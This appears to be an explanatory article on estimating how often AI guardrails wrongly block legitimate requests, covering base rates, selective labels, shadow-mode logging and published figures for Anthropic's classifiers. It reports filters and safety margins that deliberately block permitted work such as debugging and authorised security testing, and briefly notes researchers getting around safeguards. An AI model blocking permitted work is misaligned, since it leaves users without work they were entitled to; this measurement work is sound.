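# Estimating guardrail false positives in production without ground truth

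## What counts as a wrong block, and why the right answer is missing

A guardrail is an automated filter between an AI system and the people or programs that use it. It checks incoming requests, outgoing answers, or actions the system is about to take, and blocks the ones that look unsafe. Many guardrails are themselves AI models, smaller and cheaper to run than the system they protect. Guardrails sometimes let harmful requests through and sometimes block harmless ones. The second kind of error is a false positive, or, more plainly, a wrong block.

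Wrong blocks are easy to count before launch. The developer runs the guardrail on a test set that people have already labeled harmful or harmless, and counts how many harmless requests it blocks. Once the system is live, requests arrive by the million without labels. The guardrail blocks a small number of them, and the deployer (whoever runs the system) has to infer from indirect evidence how many of those it should have let through.

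A false positive rate measured on a test set is a poor substitute for an estimate from live traffic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports on detectors that check a language model's internal activations for signs of a risky request. Low false positive rates on one benchmark did not carry over to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. With thresholds set on other data, the main detectors blocked most of these harmless requests, and even the reference versions blocked 9 to 18 out of 70. The paper adds that such test sets do not estimate rates in natural traffic either. A test set can show which requests trip a filter, but not how often real users send them.

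### From a score to a decision

A typical guardrail gives each item a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter called Jev in front of a small language model, using two versions of this rule. In the simple version, Jev blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more. In the other, requests below 0.3 go straight to the model and requests at 0.9 or above are blocked. For anything in between, the model writes an answer, Jev scores it, and the user receives it only if it scores below 0.5. A request that scores 0.6 is therefore always blocked under the simple rule, but under the other rule it gets through if the answer scores below 0.5. Someone had to choose these thresholds, because the requests themselves don't determine where they should be. A lower blocking threshold catches more harm but also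 blocks more harmless requests.

Instead of refusing a blocked request outright, a system can send it to a less capable model, a gentler option called fallback. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a request trips the cybersecurity filter, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request. A fallback still counts as a block here because the guardrail has withheld what the user asked for. It probably does less harm than an outright block, and a user who gets a decent answer from the older model has less reason to complain.

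A guardrail block is different from a refusal by the model itself, which learns in training to decline some requests. The two can look much alike to the user, but any count of wrong blocks has to record them separately, as *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* does.

### One day of traffic, four rates

A hypothetical assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 200 of them are harmful, meaning here that they violate the deployer's written policy. The guardrail blocks 500 requests, of which 150 are harmful and 350 are wrong blocks.

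| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Should pass | 350 | 999,450 | 999,800 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The *block rate* is the share of all traffic that the guardrail blocks, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 500 in a million, or 0.05%. Companies sometimes publish similar figures. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, though this is not a per-request rate. The *base rate* is the share of traffic that violates the policy, here 0.02%.

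The other two rates both have the 350 wrong blocks on top. Divide them by all the traffic that should have passed, and the result is the *false positive rate*: 350 / 999,800, or 0.035%. Divide them by all blocks, and the result is the *false share of blocks*, which statisticians call the false discovery rate: 350 / 500, or 70%. Since the numerators are the same, the gap between the two rates depends only on the denominators:

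$$\frac{\text{false share of blocks}}{\text{false positive rate}} = \frac{\text{traffic that should pass}}{\text{all blocks}} = \frac{999{,}800}{500} \approx 2{,}000$$

In a single day, this filter can block only one in about 2,900 legitimate requests, even though seven in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. The rates differ because the first is a share of all legitimate requests, while the second is a share of only the blocked ones.

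The false share also moves when the filter doesn't. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $f$ for the false positive rate and $d$ for the detection rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that the filter catches (150 of 200, or 75%). Then

$$\text{false share of blocks} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi d}$$

The false share changes with the number of harmful requests, even when the filter gets no better or worse. If $f$ and $d$ stay the same but attackers send ten times as many harmful requests, 2,000 a day, the false share drops from 70% to about 19%. If they send only 20 a day, it rises to about 96%.

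Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which belong to a break-in. If the detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. At one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson worried that the security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A guardrail may act on its alarms without human review, so the false ones affect users instead of an officer.

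*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for defences against deceptive calls and requests. Precision, the share of interventions that hit a real attack (one minus the false share), varies more than tenfold across its examples. ROC AUC, the usual laboratory score for how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless items, would not change for the same detector at different base rates. The paper notes that base rates are rarely known exactly and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of them.

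The two rates are useful for different purposes. The false positive rate is closer to what an ordinary user experiences, though as an average it can hide much higher rates for some groups. If 300 of the 350 wrong blocks fell on 1,000 requests from security engineers, those engineers would lose 30% of their requests, even with an overall rate of 0.035%. The false share is what a reviewer of blocks experiences, and it suits judging whether to trust the filter's verdicts.

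All of this arithmetic started from the inner cells of the table. The deployer has only the bottom row: 500 blocked, 999,500 let through.

### Why the inner cells stay empty

Four separate obstacles keep the deployer from filling in the rest, and they don't all yield to the same remedy.

**The block prevents the outcome.** A court finds out whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who computes a score $f(X)$ for an applicant with features $X$, accepts the applicant if the score reaches a threshold, $f(X) \geq \tau$, and learns the outcome $Y$ only after accepting.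 A bank in this position can see which of its loans went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

For a guardrail the scale runs the other way (a high score means rejection), but the outcomes are still missing for the rejected cases. If a request gets through and somebody uses the answer in an attack, the deployer may eventually hear of it. If the guardrail blocks a student's homework question, nothing that happens afterward shows that the question was homework. Every wrong block is a rejected request, so no amount of data on the requests that passed will supply the missing outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a decision system come from the system one wants to improve.

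It is harder still to know what would have happened without the block. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, again for bail, that data alone can't establish what a detained person would have done if released. That requires extra assumptions, such as monotonicity (roughly, that the decision can push the outcome in only one direction). Even a correct block may have prevented nothing. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that the target of a scam might have refused anyway.

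A guardrail's operator has one advantage over a judge. A judge can't learn from a defendant's file what the defendant will do, but if the deployer keeps the text of a blocked request, a person can read it and compare it with the rules. Selective labels are therefore a serious problem for estimating whether harm would have followed, but much less of one for deciding whether the request broke the policy.

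**The harm depends on the user's intent, which the text doesn't show.** Suppose 100 people send the same request for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known software flaw. Ninety-seven are testers whose clients have hired them to break in, and three are thieves. Reading the text can't separate them, because every request is identical. Wording can also mislead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated malicious actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. An honest tester may not think to mention the client's permission. More labelling effort doesn't solve this problem, because the user's intent isn't in the log.

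**The policy is vague or disputed.** Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, observe that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, and that nobody can formally verify a verdict against a policy written in ordinary prose. They also show that a single clause can change whether a block is wrong. To one policy they added a rule that an assistant breaks the policy merely by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Blocking such an answer is an error without this rule and correct with it. Two of the three classifiers they tested had never been trained on such a rule.

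A policy need not be about harm. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses on its customer-facing assistants. An assistant's owner can choose to have the filter reject requests outside the assistant's job, such as a request for medical advice put to a ride-booking assistant. Blocking that request is then correct even if it is harmless, and a reviewer who asked only whether the request was dangerous would wrongly mark the block as a mistake.

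Privacy rules and contracts can bar staff, and sometimes other models, from looking at live requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes the result as a gap in which operators can observe a guardrail's decisions but cannot directly determine whether they are correct.

### When the operator means the block

The dispute over what counts as an error is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account, divided into four categories, of what its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 should and should not block.

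| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, exfiltrating stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, privilege escalation | Block until it can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
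| Benign use | Ordinary debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

A "dual-use" capability serves both attack and defence. Penetration testing, for example, is breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. Anthropic says that high-risk dual-use activities are part of security professionals' daily work, and that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It still blocks these activities on Fable 5. Defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software.

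When a tester with a signed contract asks for an exploit and the classifier blocks the request, the classifier has done what its makers wanted, but the tester has still lost a legitimate piece of work. Helton describes a similar case first-hand in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Anthropic's coding tool stopped Helton's request as an apparent violation of the usage policy and pointed to an application form. A few days after Helton applied, Anthropic approved the account for dual-use security work. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but it does show that the operator's view of a user can change within a week, with no change in what the user wants to do.

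Anthropic has since built that kind of exception into its policy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told users of those models that high-risk dual use was blocked by default and that defenders could apply for an adjustment. The October version, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, has three tiers of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. A user in the lowest tier may analyse malware and validate vulnerabilities, and a firm in the middle tier may do authorised penetration testing and develop exploits. All three tiers forbid requests with a stated malicious intent. Under rules like these, whether a block is wrong depends on both the request and the account that sent it, so a reviewer who sees only the request can't tell. The guardrail's statistics also miss some of the error. Anthropic said in July that it expected to decline some eligible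 applicants by mistake, and the blocks those applicants then ran into would appear as correct in the classifier's own records.

Whether a block is correct can also change over time. Anthropic counts finding vulnerabilities as high-risk only when other widely available models could not easily find them. Once another widely available model can easily find a flaw, searching for that flaw becomes low-risk. Blocking the same request may then be wrong where it was once right, even though the filter and the policy's wording have not changed.

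### The safety margin

Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get through and fewer harmful ones do. It calls these requests the safety margin. To create the margin, an operator sets the score threshold for blocking lower than it would if it cared equally about blocking benign requests and missing harmful ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Later in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

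The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and extends into benign use. Anthropic does not intend to block benign requests, and says that any blocks there are likely to be false positives that belong to the margin. Anthropic wants to keep exploits away from unverified users, but it would prefer to allow a debugging question and blocks it because the classifier can't distinguish it from a more harmful request at an acceptable risk.

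The company's August post on biology uses "false positive" in two ways. It first defines the term as the classifier firing on content outside its scope, but later applies it to very low-risk requests inside the margin, which the classifier is meant to catch. Including the second group changes the count a lot, and an outsider who reads "we reduced false positives" can't always tell which count the writer means.

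### Three yardsticks and a default

A block can be wrong under the written policy, or wrong given what the user was trying to do. Some operators might also want to exclude blocks inside the safety margin from the errors, because they agreed to accept them. These three standards give different results even in ordinary cases.

An engineer asks for help with reading firewall logs, and the guardrail blocks the request. The block is wrong under the policy, which allows log analysis, and wrong given the engineer's harmless purpose. An operator who excludes blocks in the margin from the count would still report no error. If the guardrail blocks a hired tester who asks for an exploit on Fable 5, the block is correct under the policy but wrong given the tester's purpose, and the margin is not involved. A burglar might ask an innocent-sounding question about logs to learn what traces a break-in leaves.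 Blocking that question is wrong under the policy, because the wording falls under benign use, but judged by the burglar's purpose the block is correct, if only by luck.

From here on, a "wrong block" is a block of something the written policy was meant to allow. Sandoval and Topcu use essentially this standard, counting a verdict as wrong when it conflicts with the deployer's written policy. A reviewer can usually apply it using the log and, where the policy has tiers, the account's access tier. Judging by the user's real purpose would be fairer, but hardly anyone can observe it. Blocks inside the safety margin count as wrong whenever the policy was meant to allow the request, even if the operator accepted such blocks when setting the threshold, because the user still loses the answer. The 350 in the running example include these blocks.

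The weakness of this choice is that a deployer can lower its false positive rate by writing a stricter policy, without letting through any more requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked on purpose, and it called these blocks false positives. If its policy had banned biology altogether, nearly all of them would have been correct by definition, but a nurse with a question about lab results would have been no better off. A low false positive rate therefore means little to someone who hasn't read the policy it was measured against.

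A human annotator or an AI model also has to apply the written policy. Sandoval and Topcu note that their measurements show agreement with that annotator or model, and only indirectly with the policy. The 350 in the example is exact because the example is invented, but in a real log it would depend on someone's reading of the rules.

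## What the block rate alone can show

A deployer without reviewers or labels still knows the block rate, which is 0.05% in the running example. This caps the false positive rate but barely constrains the share of blocks that are false positives.

### One equation with three unknowns

Write $b$ for the block rate, and keep $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Of $N$ requests, $\pi N$ are harmful, and the filter blocks $d\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ should pass, and the filter blocks $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. There are no other blocks, so adding the two amounts and dividing by $N$ gives

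$$b = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$$

In the example, harmful requests contribute 0.015% and wrong blocks 0.035%, which makes 0.05%.

The deployer knows only $b$, and one equation can't fix three unknowns. It can still limit them, because a filter can't catch fewer than zero harmful requests. In the worst case it catches none, every block is wrong, and $f$ reaches its maximum:

$$f \le \frac{b}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, the ceiling is 500 / 999,800, or just over 0.05%, while the true rate is 0.035%. The deployer doesn't know $\pi$ either, but it hardly changes the ceiling as long as violations are rare. The ceiling would be 0.0505% if 1% of traffic were harmful, and 0.056% if 10% were. So the deployer can state, without reading any requests, that the filter wrongly blocks at most about one legitimate request in 2,000.

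The false share of blocks is much harder to pin down:

$$\text{false share of blocks} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{b} = 1 - \frac{\pi d}{b}$$

Here $\pi$ matters a great deal, because $b$ is tiny too. The filter blocks 500 requests in a million on each of these three days:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests caught | Wrong blocks | False positive rate | False share of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
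| 10 | 10 | 490 | 0.049% | 98% |
| 200 | 150 | 350 | 0.035% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 475 | 25 | 0.0025% | 5% |

A deployer who only counts blocks can't tell these days apart.

An upper limit on $\pi$ would give a lower limit on the share of blocks that are false positives. The filter can't catch more harmful requests than there are, so this share is at least $1 - \pi/b$. If the deployer somehow knew that no more than 200 requests a day were harmful, then at least 300 of the 500 blocks, or 60%, would be wrong. If 500 or more requests could be harmful, the lower limit would be zero.

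The ceiling, like the false positive rate itself, is an average. The 1,000 requests from security engineers are only 0.1% of the traffic, so all 500 blocks could fall on them. They would then lose half their requests while the overall ceiling stayed at 0.05%. A deployer who knows which accounts belong to security firms can calculate their block rate separately. If that rate were 31%, the ceiling would guarantee those engineers little, but the deployer would know which blocks to review first.

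### Nineteen conversations

The best-documented production figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version with rules about chemical weapons on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters than with the model alone.

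That is about 19 conversations. If the filters only ever add refusals, the increase is a simple proportion, and the usual 95% interval for it is

$$0.0038 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0038 \times 0.9962}{5000}} \approx 0.0038 \pm 0.0017$$

or 0.21% to 0.55%. Sharma and colleagues used the same normal approximation for their error bars. It is a little rough for such a small count, and an exact method gives about 0.23% to 0.59%. Either way, the top of the range is more than twice the bottom. The interval also covers only the luck of the draw. It has nothing to do with whether the 19 refusals were right.

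Most of the added refusals were probably mistakes. Suppose that as many as one conversation in 10,000 sought help with chemical weapons. A sample of 5,000 would then contain 0.5 such conversations on average, and by the floor above, at least 97% of the added refusals would be mistakes. When the block rate is this far above any plausible base rate, it nearly equals the false positive rate, so treating the two as the same, as Sharma and colleagues do throughout, introduces little error. They describe an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic as having a substantial false-positive rate, which is reasonable because it is implausible that 44% of users were seeking weapons. The approximation gets worse as filters improve. For a filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic, the same base rate guarantees only that at least 80% of the blocks are wrong.

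The 0.38% also depends on the set of rules. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved methods to a different constitution, written for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The rate depends on the mix of users too, since the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a flag rate of 0.05% for a redesigned system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, logging its decisions without enforcing them. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from the year before, which makes the new system look nearly eight times better.

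Anthropic's comparison table gives a different impression, because it lists the older design at 0.073%, which makes the new system's 0.050% a reduction of about a third. The 0.073% comes from a version of the older design that Anthropic rebuilt with rules covering all four kinds of weapon and used to guard a later model. Anthropic measured that version's refusals on production traffic instead of a sample of 5,000 conversations.

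Two other differences could each account for most of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. The first is how the thresholds were set. Sharma and colleagues let their filters add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt version's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. The second is the unit, because 0.38% is a share of conversations and 0.073% is a share of queries. If conversations averaged five queries and each blocked conversation contained one blocked query, a block rate of 0.38% of conversations would equal 0.076% of queries.

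It is also unclear when the 0.05% was measured. The main text links it to the month of shadow running, but an appendix caption says the production rates of all four systems in the comparison come from the first week after deployment.

"Flag rate" is also ambiguous because the new system has two stages. A low-compute check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second, more accurate filter. The 0.05% figure counts only final decisions. A deployer who counted every first-stage flag would report a rate 110 times as high for the same system.

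A deployer can choose the block rate on WildChat by setting the threshold so that the guardrail blocks 0.1% of conversations. This controls wrong blocks in production only if almost every WildChat conversation is harmless, because correct refusals also count toward the 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption when they call the figure a false positive rate in one place; elsewhere they mostly call it a refusal rate. The deployer's users must also ask for roughly the same things as the people in the dataset.

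The second assumption did not hold very well here. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt older design and its first replacement to 0.1% on WildChat. In production, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic and the replacement 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, which is better than exceeding it, but by different amounts. A deployer with more chemists or security engineers among its users than WildChat has could just as easily see a rate above the target.

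Small samples also make the rate uncertain. A threshold set to a rate of 0.1% on 10,000 conversations falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. Even if live traffic came from exactly the same population, ten cases in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Sessions, requests and users

The published figures for Claude Fable 5 are per session, which is yet another unit. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions in early data involved no fallback, which is the source of the "less than 5%" mentioned earlier. The figure combines three filters, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). It includes both correct and incorrect blocks, and at the time Anthropic intended most biology and chemistry requests to fall back.

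A session can contain many requests, and according to Anthropic's help page, the filters check every one. Suppose that 100 users each open ten sessions of 20 requests, and that 50 of the 1,000 sessions contain a fallback. It could be that 50 users each had one request blocked, or that five users each had all 200 of their requests blocked.

| | Spread thinly | Concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with a fallback | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
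| Requests blocked | 50 of 20,000 (0.25%) | 1,000 of 20,000 (5%) |
| Users affected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

If each session has $n$ requests and the session rate is $s$, the request rate can be anywhere from $s/n$ to $s$. For sessions of 100 requests and a session rate of 5%, the lower end is 0.05%, the same as the figure for Constitutional Classifiers++. The two published numbers therefore don't show which system blocks a larger share of requests, although it is probably Fable 5, because its filters are much broader.

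Real traffic is probably closer to the concentrated column, because someone who asks one question about exploits tends to ask another. If so, most users never notice the filter, and a few can hardly use the model for their work.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch and saw it fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. This figure is higher than Anthropic's but doesn't contradict it, because it measures benchmark tasks rather than typical sessions. The article also notes that developers who used Fable 5 through its API got an outright refusal from the same flag, unless they chose to retry the request on the older model. A count of fallbacks alone would miss those refusals.

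Anthropic published the launch figure on the day of release, so it can't reflect much public use. The figure also went out of date quickly. By the time the model came back from a suspension on July 1, Anthropic had switched to the stricter cyber classifier described earlier.

### When fewer blocks means fewer wrong blocks

Later announcements give reductions instead of rates. If the base rate and the policy stay the same, the identity turns into one about changes:

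$$\Delta b = \pi\,\Delta d + (1-\pi)\,\Delta f$$

A drop in blocks can come from either term. Only if detection holds steady, so that $\Delta d = 0$, does the whole drop consist of wrong blocks. Suppose the filter in the running example goes from 500 blocks a day to 400:

| | Blocks | Harmful requests caught | Wrong blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 500 | 150 of 200 | 350 |
| Better filter | 400 | 150 of 200 | 250 |
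| Weaker filter | 400 | 50 of 200 | 350 |
| Narrower policy | 400 | 50 of 100 | 350 |

In the last row, the deployer has decided to allow 100 requests that the old policy prohibited and the old filter caught. The users who sent them are better off, but the filter makes the same number of mistakes as before, and the share of its blocks that are false has risen from 70% to 87.5%.

So a claim about fewer blocks needs a measurement of detection beside it. Cunningham and colleagues got one by paying people to try to break the safeguards. Between the rebuilt older design and the newest system, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051. Detection apparently improved while blocks declined, so wrong blocks very likely declined too, although hired attackers may not resemble real ones. An intermediate design in the same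 table refused only 0.036% of traffic but had more weaknesses than the newest system. The increase from 0.036% to 0.050% might reflect more harm caught or more wrong blocks, and the identity can't separate the two.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The figure came from testing, not live use, and because it is relative, it doesn't show how many fallbacks remain. Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't give a detection rate.

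At the same time, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules it is trained on, to exempt benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. About 85% of the earlier fallbacks would now disappear. Many of those were arguably correct blocks under the much broader launch rules, so the 85% can't be read as a fall in the classifier's error rate under a fixed policy.

The same percentage appeared in September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1. This is most likely the August reduction reported again, since Anthropic said it was deploying the new model with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anyone who took it for a further cut would conclude that biology fallbacks had fallen by almost 98% in total.

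**Cybersecurity.** Sources differ on what the 60% cyber figure for Fable 5.1 measures. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling users of its coding tool, Claude Code, to expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios reports nearly the same, for "some users". ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* instead reports a 60% reduction in false positives. An intervention is any block, right or wrong, so the wording that Kelly quotes doesn't support ITPro's version.

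It also doesn't match the launch figure for Fable 5, although both involve sessions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions have ten interventions each and the rest have none. If an update cuts the ten to four, interventions per session fall by 60%, but 5% of sessions still have at least one.

Part of the drop may come from a change in policy. In July, Anthropic still meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other models couldn't easily find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, Fable 5.1, says that the model lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the searcher is more likely to be an attacker. The new filter therefore no longer makes some blocks that were correct in July but would be wrong in September.

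The system card has better evidence on wrong blocks than the 60%. For one test, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as secure coding or incident response. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. This test estimates a false positive rate directly, but only for one kind of traffic from users of other models, and it relies on a language model's judgment of what counted as defensive. A similar test on searches for vulnerabilities sampled traffic that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so it leaves out whatever the monitoring missed.

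Fable 5.1's filters got the top score in a test of detecting harmful cyber requests. That rules out an obvious collapse in detection, but a top score can't show whether the filters have become worse at harder cases. Taken together, the results make it likely that wrong blocks on defensive work went down, but they don't show that the drop was 60%.

A false-positive rate reported for Fable may measure something other than blocks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a 1% false-positive rate on Fable 5 conversations. Its method asks the model to assess each conversation for misuse after it has answered. The method is a monitoring tool, so its flags don't take the answer away from the user. The paper counts a flag as a false positive when a stronger classifier did not also flag the conversation.

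Finally, a block rate can fall because users leave. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In the running example, 300 of the 350 wrong blocks fall on 1,000 requests from security engineers. If those engineers leave, the filter blocks 200 requests a day instead of 500, and only 50 of the 200 are wrong. The false positive rate drops from 0.035% to 0.005% and the false share from 70% to 25%, without any change to the filter.

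## Counterfactual logging: recording the decision that was not enforced

Counterfactual logging records what a guardrail would have done under other settings, or what would have happened if a blocked request had gone through. A deployer can learn more from these records than from a count of blocks alone, which covers only what the guardrail did. To collect them, the deployer can run a filter without enforcing it, replay stored traffic through a new filter, generate the answers that blocks withheld, or release a few blocked requests at random.

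A log entry such as "would have blocked, score 0.62" records what the filter would have done, which is easy to mistake for a label. The deployer still has to find out whether blocking would have been right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes an experiment modelled on real fraud detection, in which later models train on cases flagged by earlier models, with every flagged case labelled as fraud. Any false positives among those cases become wrong training labels.

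Credit scoring gives an idea of the harm. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using records of rejected loan applicants. A model that ignored these applicants had an AUC of 0.798, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered the AUC to 0.668, the worst result of all the methods tested.

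### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the deployer runs a filter on live traffic and logs its decisions without enforcing them. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month. In the running example, the filter would flag 500 requests in a day of shadow mode. The 150 harmful ones would reach the model unless an older filter were still blocking them.

Each flagged request still gets an answer and the conversation continues, so a reviewer has more evidence than the text of a blocked request would provide. The log should record the request, the answer, the score, the threshold, and the filter and policy versions. With the raw scores, the deployer can later recount the flags at any threshold. The policy version matters because a reviewer who judges a July request by September's rules may mark a correct flag as a mistake.

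The number of flags in shadow mode can differ from the number of blocks after launch. If a live filter blocks the first message of a conversation, the user may give up. In shadow mode the same user carries on, and the filter may flag the next five messages. Counting only the first flag in each conversation removes that inflation, but it misses the second block that some users would have run into after rephrasing a blocked request. A similar problem arises within a single answer. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built read an answer in batches while the model writes it, and in live use one flag stops the rest of the answer. In shadow mode the model finishes the answer, so the log has to record where in the answer the first flag occurred.

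Shadow mode can't show how people react to blocks, because it doesn't block anything. If the filter were enforced, some users would complain or leave, and attackers would start looking for a way around it.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small case from an independent researcher's own system. The software was a quality monitor, not a safety filter, and looked for internal errors that a language model had turned into plausible text. Its first production run in shadow mode exposed a systematic false positive, which Wu fixed before the monitor could affect anything. The monitor ran clean for the next 26 days. Wu had set the criteria for going live before reading the shadow data, which makes it harder to rationalize a launch.

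Once live, the monitor flagged nothing in 12 observed days, so Wu reported its precision as undefined. A monitor may also flag nothing because it isn't working. During development, Wu found that the monitor's enforcing mode had silently done nothing.

### Log-only modes in commercial guardrails

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell guardrails with a log-only setting, but the conditions differ.

**Amazon Bedrock Guardrails.** AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced a detect mode in April 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). In this mode the guardrail takes no action and returns its findings in a trace, a record attached to the response. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a violence filter set to high strength, which would block even text it detects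 with low confidence. The trace records the detection, the low confidence, the high strength and that the guardrail took no action. The deployer can guess from this that a weaker setting would let the text through, and AWS suggests trying one and evaluating again.

"Low" covers a range of scores, though, so it doesn't show how close the text was to the next band. A separate interface that AWS released in June 2026 is better suited to this kind of logging. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and never blocks anything. The deployer's own software applies the threshold and can log it.

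**Google Model Armor.** Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes an "Inspect only" mode, which detects violations without blocking them, and an "Inspect and block" mode. The command in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* connects Model Armor to Google's agent platform in inspect-only mode by default, so deployers who want to block violations have to change the setting. Deployers must also turn on cloud logging to see the results.

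The same page warns that requests go ahead unscreened when Model Armor is unreachable or hits an internal error. If the deployer logs these requests the same way as those that were screened and passed, an outage looks like an improvement. In the running example, an outage covering a tenth of the traffic would cut the flags from 500 to about 450.

Microsoft's Azure filters have two settings in its Foundry service, "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". An annotation contains the risk category, a severity level and whether the filter acted. Foundry offers "Annotate" for models but not for agents, so this setting can't be used to run an agent's guardrail in shadow mode.

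Access is also narrower, since Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* requires approval for annotate-only mode. According to a newer Microsoft page, turning filters partly or fully off requires approval, only "managed customers" can apply, and it is currently impossible to become one. A partial workaround seems possible, because every customer can set the severity at which a filter blocks, and Microsoft allows annotations at severity levels that don't trigger a block. A deployer could therefore block only high-severity content and log what a stricter setting would have caught.

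### Replaying stored traffic

When the deployer has a new version of the filter, it can run yesterday's requests through both versions and review only the ones on which they disagree. Here is one such comparison for the running example:

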